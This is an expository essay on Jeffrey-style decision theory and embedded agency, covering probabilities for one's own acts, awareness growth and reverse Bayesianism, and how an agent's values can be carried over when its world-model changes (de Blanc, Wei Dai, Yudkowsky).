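| Windfall | 0.000001 | 50 |

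The agent prefers the windfall to fine weather, so in Savage's theory she must also prefer "war if heads, windfall if tails" to "war if heads, fine weather if tails". With a fair coin, the first is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 50 = −25 and the second 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1 = −49.5.

Jeffrey's theory gives the opposite ranking when we join the same things with "or":

U(war or fine weather) = (0.001 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1) / 0.501 ≈ 0.8

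U(war or windfall) = (0.001 × (−100) + 0.000001 × 50) / 0.001001 ≈ −99.9

If she learned that there would be either war or fine weather, she would be 99.8 per cent sure of fine weather. If she learned that there would be either war or a billion-dollar windfall, she would be 99.9 per cent sure of war, and the small chance of the money would hardly reassure her.

The rankings differ because Jeffrey's theory weights each proposition in a disjunction by its own probability. In a lottery, the person describing it sets the probabilities of the prizes, and in Savage's theory they come from the states. In both cases, one can replace fine weather with a windfall and keep the chance at one half. In Jeffrey's theory, the same replacement changes the probability from 0.5 to one in a million. Mentioning a coin doesn't change the weighting. If the coin is independent of everything else, "heads and war,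 or tails and fine weather" still has a desirability of about 0.8, because heads doesn't make war more likely.

The two theories don't contradict each other here, since a coin that controls wars is different from a disjunction. If the agent comes to think that someone may have built a machine that starts a war on heads, her algebra can include propositions about that machine, and she can value its two versions at −25 and −49.5. Jeffrey's theory doesn't require her to consider such machines.

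### Can an agent have probabilities for its own acts?

Richness requires the gardener to assign a probability to covering her seedlings. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that this is absurd. Herrmann examines his arguments, among others, at length.

When an agent chooses between covering her seedlings and leaving them bare, her probability of covering them cancels out, so the claim that such probabilities play no part in a decision is true of this choice. But she needs that probability to evaluate other propositions, such as frost, which is less bad the surer she is that she will cover the seedlings.

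Spohn also argued from betting. We usually expect to be able to infer an agent's probability for an event from the odds at which it will bet on that event. Covering the seedlings is worth 1.7 more to the gardener than leaving them bare. If someone offers her a bet that she will leave them bare, she can make sure of winning, so she will accept if the gain is more than 1.7. She doesn't care whether she has to stake 1 or 100 to win that gain, so we can't infer her probability of leaving them bare from the odds she accepts.

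Włodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek replied that offering the bet changes the probability it is supposed to measure. She may think it unlikely that she will leave the seedlings bare until a generous offer makes her sure she will. So bets are a bad way to measure the probability of one's own acts, but she may have had such a probability all along. Rabinowicz added that Spohn's argument would also rule out probabilities for what she will do next spring, which even most philosophers on Spohn's side want to allow.

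### What are the agent's options?

Assigning probabilities to acts doesn't determine which propositions are an agent's acts. In the original gardener example, "there is no frost" is more desirable than either of the gardener's acts, so she would choose it if she simply chose the most desirable proposition. Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition that the agent can make true if it pleases, but his theory doesn't specify which propositions these are. Herrmann counts this as a failure of richness, because somebody outside the model has to supply the options. The 2025 post doesn't claim to solve all the problems of embedded agency.

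Listing an agent's options is harder than it sounds. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) imagines someone who finds a berry that may be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. She thinks it is 90 per cent likely to be tutsan, and eating a blueberry is worth 1, eating a tutsan berry −20 and eating nothing 0. If "I eat a blueberry" is an option, its desirability is 1 and she should choose it. If the option is instead "I eat this berry", its desirability is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17.9 and she should eat nothing. The second description is right even if the berry is in fact a blueberry, because an option must not contain information that she lacks.

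Even "I raise my arm" is too strong to serve as an option, since it entails that the agent isn't paralysed. Someone who dreads paralysis would then have a reason to keep raising her arm. If we weaken the option to "I decide to raise my arm", it may no longer distinguish between the things the agent can do. Jeffrey's example was a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind. He chooses among thousands of slightly different postures and could not describe any of them.

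Jeffrey proposed that a choice can be a shift in probabilities, as in his account of uncertain evidence. The marksman's decision makes some outcomes more likely without making any of them certain. Schwarz finds this idea attractive but incomplete, because it doesn't say which shifts are available. A robot that tries to move left may succeed with probability 0.8, or 0.5 if it suspects that the floor is slippery, and it needs a way to work out these numbers. He proposes adding a new element to the agent's algebra, a bare label, for each command that the agent can send to its motors. The robot learns by experience how likely it is to move left given a certain label, and revises that probability when the floor is wet.

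This works well for a robot whose designers know its motor commands. But the designers still supply the list of labels, so the agent's options come from outside its own picture of the world, which Herrmann wanted to avoid.

### Desirability tracking

Herrmann tries to identify an agent's options from its existing attitudes. He proposes that an agent sees itself as controlling something if its probabilities follow its desirabilities, so that learning something that makes an act more desirable also makes the act more probable.

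The strictest version applies to a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. Anything the agent might learn that would make a member the most desirable must also make the agent certain of that member, and for each member there must be something the agent might learn that would do both. Learning nothing counts too. The desirabilities are conditional on the content of what the agent learns, and the probabilities are conditional on the agent actually learning it.

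Suppose the gardener has no cover tonight but can carry her pots indoors, which is worth 6 whatever the weather. Leaving them outside is worth 0 with frost and 10 without. She has a 50 per cent chance of hearing a forecast, which is always right. If she hears nothing, she will leave the pots outside, because the expected value of doing so is 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is more than the 6 from carrying them indoors.

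| | Probability | What she does | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, and she hears the forecast | 0.15 | Carries the pots in | 6 |
| Frost, and she hears nothing | 0.15 | Leaves them out | 0 |
| No frost | 0.7 | Leaves them out | 10 |

Given frost, carrying the pots in is worth 6 and leaving them out is worth 0, so if she hears that frost is coming, she is certain to carry them in. If she hears nothing, her initial desirabilities apply. These are 6 for carrying the pots in and 7/0.85 ≈ 8.2 for leaving them out, so she is certain to leave them out. "In" and "out" therefore pass the test. "Frost" and "no frost" fail it because, if she hears nothing, the probability of no frost stays at 0.7 even though she much prefers it, at 10 against 3. The test correctly implies that she controls the pots but not the weather.

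A weaker version, for agents that can only try, requires only that learning move the probability in the right direction, not all the way to 1.

Herrmann leaves open whether passing these tests is enough for control, but it probably isn't. Suppose a neighbour hears the radio forecast exactly when the gardener does, and carries in the gardener's pots whenever the gardener would want them in. The numbers in the table stay the same, so the partition still passes, but the gardener has done nothing. Herrmann suggests that one could strengthen the test by asking what the agent's learning causes, which would exclude the neighbour's help.

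An agent that does have control can also fail the strict test. Suppose the gardener has her cover again and the forecast works as before. Covered seedlings are worth 8 with frost and 9 without. If she hears nothing, she covers them, because 8.7 is more than 7. She leaves them bare only if she hears that there will be no frost. Leaving them bare therefore has an initial desirability of 10, while covering them has (0.3 × 8 + 0.35 × 9)/0.65 ≈ 8.5, so the test requires that hearing nothing make her certain to leave them bare. It makes her certain to cover them instead, so she fails the test even though the choice is entirely hers.

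### Evidence, causes and acts of probability 0

Leaving the seedlings bare scores so well in this example because it is a sign that she has heard good news. Decision theorists disagree about whether such signs should count. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest desirability, so it counts everything the act is evidence for, while causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* emphasizes that Jeffrey's framework represents beliefs and desires and doesn't settle which rule to follow. Jeffrey originally combined it with the evidential rule, but Joyce and Bradley have given causal versions.

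A causal measure of desirability would fix the test if it valued leaving the seedlings bare at 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7. But this sum includes the value of leaving them bare in a frost, which the gardener is certain she will never do. Austerity removes that proposition from her algebra, so it also removes the comparison that explains why she covers the seedlings.

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that an agent can't have probabilities for the acts it is choosing between. An agent that is sure it will choose rationally must give probability 0 to every act except the best (leaving ties aside). If an act with probability 0 isn't available, then the best act is the only one available, and the advice to choose the best act never rules anything out. Frederic Schick had already shown that the agent need not even think itself rational, because the problem arises for any agent that can foresee its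 own choice, whatever rule it uses to choose.

Joyce replied to Levi that an agent can be certain it won't do something and still regard it as available, because it would perform the act if it decided to. Hájek similarly held that you can be certain you will choose the red wine and still be able to choose the white. Herrmann objects that this gives the agent a power it is sure it will never use, which violates austerity.

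His own answer is that the agent becomes certain of what it will do only when it finishes deliberating. Before she hears the forecast, the gardener gives carrying in the pots a probability of 0.15, because she doesn't know what the forecast will be. The probability goes to 0 or 1 once she has finished learning and working out whatever is relevant. On this view, Levi is right about the end of deliberation, but an agent can have ordinary probabilities for its acts until then.

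An agent with nothing left to learn or work out therefore has no options. If the gardener hears the forecast at noon and makes up her mind, by the time she picks up the first pot in the evening she no longer controls whether the pots come in. Herrmann accepts this, and says he can preserve deliberation but not a moment of genuine choice. Many people will find that hard to believe. Anyone who wants the gardener to have a choice in the evening has to relax austerity, at least for her own acts.

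Austerity also makes it hard to say what an agent should have done. Suppose it enters one of two rooms, finds nothing, and learns that there was $100 in the other. It can't consider having entered the other room, because it now gives that probability 0. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein propose that "I should have gone into the other room" is often a lesson about similar future choices. This is plausible if the agent will face such choices.

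A commenter was more worried about counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid $100 on tails. On tails, the predictor asks for the $100. Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average. An agent that has seen the coin land tails assigns heads probability 0, so if the offer will never come again, its current desirabilities give it no reason to pay. A decision rule would have to use the agent's probabilities from before the toss to recommend paying.

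## What happens to an agent's values when it gains new concepts?

Philosophers and economists call it awareness growth when an agent comes to consider a proposition for the first time. This differs from conditioning, which only moves probability among propositions already in the agent's algebra. Bolker's theorem concerns preferences over one such fixed algebra. An agent that has seen a coin land tails drops heads from its preference ranking, but it could consider heads before seeing the result. A diamond maximizer that has never conceived of a neutron has no propositions about neutrons to consider.

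In the most favourable case, every old proposition survives in a larger algebra. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe two ways this can happen, using the example of someone deciding whether to go to the cinema. She knows that tonight's film is in French or German and that it is a thriller or a comedy, which gives four possibilities. In refinement, she realises that the language may be easy or hard, which matters because she speaks both languages badly, and each possibility divides in two. In expansion, she realises instead that the film may be a drama, and she adds a French drama and a German drama to the original four. After expansion, "the film is a thriller or a comedy" is no longer a tautology for her and may be false.

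### Dividing an old value

Suppose an agent gives "there is a diamond in the box" a desirability of 6. It then learns to distinguish mined diamonds from diamonds grown in a laboratory. If there is a diamond in the box, the agent thinks it is mined with probability 0.9 and laboratory-grown with probability 0.1. Let u₁ be the desirability of a mined diamond in the box and u₂ that of a grown one. If the agent keeps its old value, the desirability rule requires

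0.9·u₁ + 0.1·u₂ = 6.

An agent that doesn't care where diamonds come from can assign 6 to both kinds. One that prefers mined diamonds can assign 6.5 to mined and 1.5 to grown, since 0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 6. One that prefers grown diamonds can assign 5 to mined and 15 to grown, since 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. The axioms allow all three pairs and infinitely many others.

The equation limits the desirability of the common kind much more than that of the rare kind. If every desirability lies between 0 and 10, u₁ must lie between about 5.56 and 6.67, while u₂ can be anything from 0 to 10. But the rare kind may become more common. Once the agent can choose between a box with a mined diamond and a box with a grown one, it compares u₁ with u₂, and the old value of 6 doesn't affect the choice. If u₁ is 6.5 and u₂ is 1.5, the agent would give up grown diamonds for mined ones. Without the 0 to 10 limit,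 u₁ could also be 5 and u₂ 15, and the agent would then give up mined diamonds for grown ones.

The axioms don't even require the agent to keep a desirability of 6 for "There is a diamond in the box." Suppose it decides that mined diamonds are worth 6 and grown ones nothing. That sentence then has a desirability of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4. The new ranking can still satisfy every axiom on the new algebra, because no axiom connects rankings of different algebras. Given a choice between the diamond and a box of sapphires worth 5.8, the agent would have chosen the diamond before and would choose the sapphires now, although it has learned nothing about what is in either box.

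Under Joyce's requirement of extendibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to most decision theorists, it was reasonable for the agent to have no view about grown diamonds. But all three pairs extend its old preferences coherently, so the requirement doesn't help the agent choose among them.

### Reverse Bayesianism

An agent that wants to change as little as possible needs a rule for what to keep. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the economists Karni and Vierø proposed the best-known rule, that awareness growth should preserve the ratios between old probabilities. Suppose the cinema-goer gives a thriller a probability of 0.6 and a comedy 0.4. If she then thinks of dramas and gives them 0.2, she should reduce the others to 0.48 and 0.32, which are still in the ratio 3 to 2. The rule is conditioning in reverse, because if she later learns that the film isn't a drama,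 conditioning takes her back to 0.6 and 0.4.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences. They start with a set of acts and a set of consequences, and define a state as a complete list of which consequence each act would have. Two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states, five of them new. If it discovers a third act instead, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two, one for each consequence the new act could have. They also cover the discovery that an act can have a consequence the agent had thought impossible for it. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They did not know that the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the water.

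At each stage, the agent's preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory. Two further conditions connect the stages. The agent must rank lotteries over the old consequences as it did before, and its preferences must stay consistent across the old and new states. For example, suppose the agent discovers a new consequence. If two acts have the same results in all the new states, the agent must rank them as it ranked their counterparts on the old states. These conditions imply the ratio rule. They also imply that each old consequence keeps its old utility, up to the choice of zero and unit.

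The theory does not determine how likely or how good a new consequence is. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this for probabilities, and reply that Bayesian theory does not explain where an agent's first probabilities come from either. Their reply is fair, but it does not help an agent decide what a new thing is worth.

The theory also doesn't cover the diamond example, because none of its three kinds of discovery divides an old consequence in two. Jeffrey's theory allows such divisions, but it has no layer of final consequences whose utilities an agent could carry over.

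The derivation also assumes that preferences determine probabilities, which they usually don't in Jeffrey's theory. The gardener's preferences fitted a probability ratio of either 1:1 or 3:1 between a bumper crop and a blight. She could refine her algebra and keep every old preference, but still change from one ratio to the other. She would also have to preserve something like Joyce's confidence ranking to rule this out.

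Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) defends conservative rules for agents that cannot form attitudes to every contingency. Its framework is closer to the one at issue here, since it builds on Jeffrey's theory and the theorems of Bolker and Joyce. For refinement, Bradley holds that an agent has no reason to change its attitude to a proposition merely because it can now divide that proposition more finely. For expansion, he says the agent should "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences" (quoted in Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, 2021).

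Bradley's rules therefore apply to values as well as beliefs. In the diamond example, the agent would keep its value of 6, which rules out the change to 5.4 but leaves open the choice among (6, 6), (6.5, 1.5) and (5, 15).

### When old attitudes should change

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. They first restrict it to pairs of incompatible basic propositions, which contain no "not", "and" or "or". Without this restriction, the probabilities of "thriller" and "not a thriller" would have to stay in the same ratio. Since they sum to 1, neither could change, and the cinema-goer could not make room for dramas by lowering the probabilities of both thrillers and comedies.

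Even the restricted rule fails in a version of the cinema example. The cinema-goer thinks the owner is rather simple-minded, so when it occurs to her that films differ in how hard their language is, she becomes confident that he has chosen one with easy language. She associates easy language with thrillers, so she also becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. Suppose she started with a probability of 0.5 each for thriller and comedy. She now gives easy language a probability of 0.8, and gives a thriller 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is hard. Her new probability of a thriller is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The ratio of thriller to comedy has gone from 1:1 to 62:38, and she doesn't seem to have done anything irrational.

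A defender of the rule could say that the agent is only correcting an earlier oversight, because she already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she couldn't have made the inference without the distinction between easy and hard language, which had not occurred to her. Another defence divides the change into two steps, in which the agent first adds the new distinction while keeping her old ratios, and then revises her probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step. The defence also makes the rule very weak, because unless something limits the second step, an agent can keep her ratios for an instant and then change them to almost anything.

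The example from physics is less clear-cut. Nineteenth-century physicists had opinions about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion, and special relativity changed those opinions. But the physicists also came to accept the theory, so this case mixes awareness growth with ordinary learning.

Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker principle, Awareness Rigidity, which requires the agent's old probabilities to stay the same conditional on the old tautology. When the cinema-goer thinks of dramas, for example, her probability of a thriller, given that the film is a thriller or a comedy, should still be 0.6. But refinement doesn't change the tautology, so in those cases the principle requires every old probability to stay the same, and the simple-minded owner is again a counterexample. They leave open whether a rational agent can violate the principle in cases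 of expansion.

Their arguments are about belief, but they also affect values, because desirabilities are weighted by probabilities. As the cinema-goer becomes surer that the language is easy, the desirability of "the film is a thriller" moves towards that of an easy thriller. An agent can also have reasons unrelated to probability for revising a value. If it gave diamonds a 6 while picturing only mined ones, and it cares about their age, 5.4 may express its values better.

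### The same attitudes, different answers

Mahtani gives two examples that pose a deeper problem for rules of this kind. In the first, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and assign probability 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob, so you also assign 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

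If the probabilities of the landlord and "a tenant" keep their 1:1 ratio, each must stay at 0.5, because one or the other is singing. If the landlord and Bob also keep their ratio, Bob must stay at 0.5 too. This leaves a probability of 0 for the other tenant, so you can't take the new possibility seriously. The sensible response is to keep the landlord and Bob equal and let the probability of "a tenant" rise, for example to 0.6, with 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for the other tenant.

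The second example is a fair ten-pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads, tails and "a lion lands face up" a probability of 0.5 each. Then you find out that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. This time you should keep heads and tails at 0.5 each and move some of the lion's probability to Stonehenge, for example 0.1, which leaves 0.4 for the lion.

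Heads corresponds to the landlord, tails to "a tenant", the lion to Bob, and Stonehenge to the other tenant. The two examples have the same old probabilities and logical relations but different right answers, so a rule that uses only those probabilities and relations will get at least one example wrong. In an earlier manuscript, Steele and Stefánsson restricted the ratio rule to cases where the new proposition is irrelevant to the comparison of the old ones. Mahtani shows that this restricted rule permits the sensible answer about the singer, but makes heads less likely than tails whenever Stonehenge has a probability above zero.

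In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds by separating awareness growth into two stages. The agent first revises what it is aware of and then extends its beliefs, and he argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule like reverse Bayesianism for the second. In the singer example, "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" are the same proposition in your old algebra, because you consider exactly the same possibilities for both. They are different propositions in the new algebra, so you have to decide which one takes the place of the old one before you can apply the ratio rule. The rule gives the sensible answer if you choose "Bob", or "tails" over "lion" in the coin example, but the old algebra doesn't determine which to choose.

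The same ambiguity affects preferences. Suppose the cinema-goer values a thriller at 8 and a comedy at 3, so going to the cinema is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. Staying at home is worth 5.5, so she prefers to go. For her, "I go to the cinema" is the same proposition as "I go and see a thriller or a comedy". Then she thinks of dramas and gives them a probability of 0.2. If she must still prefer "I go to the cinema" to staying at home, with her other values and ratios unchanged, a drama must be worth more than 3.5, because 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 5.5. But a preference she formed without thinking of dramas is no reason to like them. If she only has to keep preferring a thriller or a comedy to staying at home, she can value a drama at 1. Going is then worth 5, and she stays at home. The second reading of Bradley's rule is clearly better, but under it even a conservative agent may have to give up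 the preference it was about to act on.

The theory also doesn't have to assume that all the old possibilities remain possible. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalize the original version so that discovering a new consequence can rule out states the agent had considered possible.

### Were the values there all along?

Mahtani instead thinks her examples show that people often have attitudes to propositions they have never consciously considered. Suppose the other tenant shouts from the shower, and you realize who is there. If this is your first visit and the flat looks like communal accommodation, you will be mildly surprised. If Bob and his landlord are old friends who tell you everything, you will be astonished. Mahtani argues that the best explanation of this difference is that you already had different attitudes in the two cases to there being another tenant, in the form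 of dispositions to react. Such dispositions could also explain why the singer and the coin call for different responses.

Her examples concern belief, but the idea seems just as plausible for values. Someone who has never heard of laboratory-grown diamonds may already be disposed to shrug or to feel cheated when a jeweller mentions them. If she would shrug, desirabilities of 6 and 6 describe her values better than 6.5 and 1.5. If she would feel cheated, 6.5 and 1.5 describe them better. For someone with such a disposition, the desirabilities of the old propositions recorded only part of what she valued, and asking her about laboratory-grown diamonds would have revealed the rest.

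Relying on this for an agent that discovers new physics has two problems. First, Mahtani sets aside radically new concepts, and the neutron was surely one for an agent that thought atoms were basic. Second, a disposition need not express a value. A program that gives a score of zero to anything it doesn't recognize is disposed to give zero to grown diamonds, but only because somebody wrote the code that way. In Soares's story, the tool that looked for carbon atoms had this kind of disposition towards nuclear physics, and that disposition caused the trouble.

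### Starting with a large enough algebra

An agent could avoid awareness growth if its initial algebra contained every concept it would ever need. Discovering neutrons would then be ordinary learning. The agent would already assign desirabilities to propositions about neutrons, and it would condition on what it found out.

Bolker's axioms use an atomless algebra, in which every proposition can be divided forever, but they don't guarantee that the agent can divide a proposition in any particular way. For example, an algebra that describes a pointer's position on a dial divides endlessly by position but contains nothing about the pointer's colour. If we add the colours red and blue, the new algebra has the same structure as the old one, since we can match the positions of a red pointer with the lower half of the old dial and those of a blue pointer with the upper half. So the structure of an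 algebra doesn't show which concepts the agent has.

A more modest approach is to add a catch-all, a proposition such as "the film is something else", for whatever the agent has not thought of. Expansion then becomes refinement of the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of such a proposition, because the agent would need some grasp of all the possibilities to consider those it can't describe. They concede that abstractness is a matter of degree and that an agent may well have propositions of this form. Chloé de Canson has argued that rationality requires them, but Steele and Stefánsson don't think it obviously does and would rather not build the requirement into their model. A theorist could also add the catch-all from outside and give it probability 0 on the agent's behalf. This wouldn't work in Bolker's theory, which excludes propositions with probability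 0 from the ranking, and conditioning could never raise the probability above 0.

A catch-all with positive probability also needs a desirability. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) develop a theory in which an agent has beliefs about how likely it is to discover unknown consequences and assigns a utility to consequences it can't yet imagine. This can help an agent decide how cautious to be. Suppose the cinema-goer values "something else" at 4, then thinks of dramas and gives them half of the catch-all's probability. If she still values the original catch-all at 4, the desirabilities of a drama and of whatever remains must average to 4. They could be 4 and 4, 1 and 7, or 7 and 1, so she has the same freedom as the agent with the diamonds.

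The defence is strongest if the agent doesn't have to store its algebra as a list. An embedded agent has finite memory, but it can store a finite set of rules that generates infinitely many sentences, as a logical inductor does, and consider each sentence only when needed. If its language can describe any computable test, some sentence describes a test that distinguishes grown diamonds from mined ones, even if the agent has never considered that sentence. In this sense, an agent smaller than its world could have a vocabulary for many future concepts from the start.

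It would still need desirabilities for these sentences. It can't store infinitely many numbers, so it must either compute a sentence's desirability by a general rule or settle it when the sentence first comes up. If it waits, it has to choose between (6, 6) and (5, 15) just as before. If it uses a rule, somebody has to find one that gives sensible values to propositions about neutrons before anyone has thought of a neutron. In a sufficiently rich language, discovering a concept can amount to discovering a sentence the language already contained, but the language doesn't supply that rule.

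## What if an old concept has no counterpart in the new picture?

The cinema-goer could still think about thrillers after dramas occurred to her, and an agent that learns about laboratory-grown diamonds can still think about diamonds. Sometimes, though, the old concept has no counterpart in the new picture. In the late eighteenth century, many chemists thought that heat was a fluid, caloric, which flowed from hot bodies into cold ones. Antoine Lavoisier included it in his list of elements in 1789. Physicists later concluded that heat is the disordered motion of particles and that there is no such fluid.

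Suppose a caloric theorist values "this room is rich in caloric" at 8 and "this room is poor in caloric" at 2, and assumes that one of them is true. When she becomes certain of the new theory, both propositions get probability 0 and drop out of her preference ranking, as does their disjunction, which was a tautology in her old algebra. Her new algebra contains "the particles in this room move fast" and "the particles in this room move slowly". In the diamond example, the old value had to be a weighted average of the two new ones. Here the weights would be the probabilities of fast and slow particles given that the room is rich in caloric, which are undefined (0/0). She can therefore value fast and slow particles at 8 and 2, at 5 and 5, or at 2 and 8, because her old desirabilities don't constrain the new ones.

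Keeping a 0.001 probability that caloric exists wouldn't help her. She would still assign a value of 8, but only to rooms that really contain caloric. This is how Soares's diamond-making system came to prefer one gram of diamond in a world it thought almost impossible.

The difficulty arises for an agent that never considered the new theory. A careful caloric theorist could have avoided it. Francis Bacon had argued in 1620 that heat is motion, so she could have given that hypothesis some probability and decided how much she would value a warm room if it were true. Conditioning on the hypothesis would then have given her the new values.

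### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc proposed a method that transfers utilities even when the agent no longer believes in any of its old states. It applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent's action and the previous state determine the probabilities of the new state, which in turn determines the probabilities of what the agent senses. The old and new models can have completely different states, but they share the same actions and sensations because de Blanc treats these as fixed features of the agent's body.

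The method looks for a map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state *s* is then the average of the old utilities,

U'(s) = φ(o₁|s)U(o₁) + φ(o₂|s)U(o₂) + ...,

where o₁, o₂ and so on are the old states.

De Blanc chooses φ together with a second map, from old states to new ones, by measuring how well each model can simulate the other. We translate a new state into the old model, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will sense should also match after translation. De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation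 to the other. He chooses the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Standing at the right end has utility 1 and standing anywhere else has utility 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's search program, which started from random maps and made small improvements, got stuck in several different places. The best of ten runs produced this φ:

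| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fifth square gets utility 1 and the others get 0, so the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

Other goals give less obvious results. If the agent had valued the third of the four squares at 10 and the rest at 0, the fourth new square would be worth 10 and the middle one 4.96. An agent that cared about being third from the left would find this wrong, and one that cared about being next to the right-hand end would give the middle square no value. De Blanc also observes that mapping from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. This holds when we start from the old model, where each square returns to itself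 with a probability of at least 0.85, but not when we start from the middle square of the new corridor, which returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours.

The method can't translate a preference about something that makes no difference to what the agent can do or sense. Suppose a sealed box contains either a red ball or a blue one, no action ever opens it, and the agent wants the ball to be red. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the states' labels. A map that swaps red and blue therefore has the same mismatch as one that doesn't, so the method can't determine which is right.

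Every new state also gets a utility, even if no old state resembles it. A large total mismatch could be a warning, but de Blanc doesn't say how large it must be before the agent should distrust the translation.

He called the method ad hoc, said it would take too much computation for large models, and left others to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors change. He also questioned his own starting point, which separates uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about the state within a model. A programmer could instead write one large model, give utilities to some of its states, and have the agent generalize to the rest.

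### Could the map carry desirabilities?

We can restate the method for propositions. Let A₁, A₂ and so on be incompatible old propositions that cover every case the agent used to consider, let B be a new proposition, and read φ as the probability of each old proposition given B. Then

U(B) = P(A₁|B)U(A₁) + P(A₂|B)U(A₂) + ....

This follows from the desirability rule if the old and new propositions belong to a single algebra and B makes no difference to how good things are once we know which old proposition is true. We apply the rule again to disjunctions of new propositions. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be on any of the five squares, "I am on one of the last two squares" has desirability 0.5.

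Both conditions are hard to meet. The second means that new distinctions never matter in themselves. A laboratory-grown diamond would inherit the 6 the agent gave diamonds in general, so the method would choose values of 6 and 6 over 6.5 and 1.5 regardless of whether the agent cares where diamonds come from. Old desirabilities may also depend on beliefs that are about to change. The gardener's value for frost changed with her probability of covering the seedlings, so a translation that kept the old value could be wrong by the next evening.

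The first condition fails in just the cases that de Blanc cared about. An agent that has found a fifth square gives probability 0 to the proposition that it is on the second of four squares. The 0.503 in the table measures how closely one state's behaviour resembles another's. It may be sensible to assign value by resemblance, but Jeffrey's axioms do not imply that principle.

### Rescue, or give up?

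De Blanc suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values. The computer engineer Wei Dai took up the suggestion in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) but was less hopeful. He imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and has a utility function defined over everyday objects such as coins and pets. When a prankster replaces the robot's model of the world with modern particle physics, the robot crashes because its utility function no longer receives inputs of the right type.

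People divide the world into themselves, other people and inanimate matter, none of which is basic in physics. Wei Dai thinks we have avoided the robot's fate by not really upgrading. We keep our everyday picture and our values, and consult physics for particular calculations, so we never have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. He doubts this will work in a future where someone may have a zillion copies, or where minds merge into groups without clear boundaries.

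Wei Dai then asked what would be wrong with saying that "the solution set may just be null". Many people dislike arbitrariness in morality, so they would accept only a principled translation of their values into physics. But evolution put our everyday picture together piecemeal, and perhaps no principled translation exists. A commenter replied that the problem seems to have too many solutions, since many different translations would have the robot collect coins in a familiar house. This is probably right, but it doesn't answer Wei Dai's worry. If many translations fit equally well and nothing favours one of them, someone who insists on a principled choice still can't make one.

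Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* that if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default value that other thing in the same way. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the motion of particles. They could despair that the universe contains no real heat. Yudkowsky thinks this reaction confuses the fact that heat isn't basic with the judgement that only basic heat is worth having, which nobody has to accept.

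But Yudkowsky doesn't claim that consistency requires the rule. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth is consistent and doesn't want to start caring again, and an agent that values the motion of particles is equally consistent. Someone who is still confused could become either kind of agent. Yudkowsky can only appeal to that person's existing intuitions, and he suggests that ending up valuing nothing isn't very sensible.

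Yudkowsky uses caloric to show that there is sometimes a third option. A person who has decided that caloric is what makes warmth good could look for whatever in the new physics is most like a fluid, perhaps electricity, or she could give up on warmth. The third option is to go back to the feeling she had before she adopted the theory and find its place in the new physics. Yudkowsky prefers this when a value grew out of a factual mistake. He would treat someone the same way if she had believed that goodness is whatever God commands and then lost her faith.

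In Jeffrey's theory, this is like the choice between "Bob" and "a tenant" in the singer example. "This room is warm" and "this room is rich in caloric" were one proposition in the caloric theorist's old algebra but are two in the new one. If she replaces the old proposition with "warm", its value of 8 carries over, and she only has to divide it among the different ways a room can be warm. If she replaces it with "rich in caloric", she assigns the 8 to an impossible proposition.

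Going back isn't always an improvement either. The Arbital article points out that Christian beliefs about souls helped bring about the movement against slavery. Someone who no longer believes in souls may want to keep the conviction that everyone has equal rights, although she might never have reached it without that belief. If she discards every value with a factual error in its history, she could lose some of her best ones.

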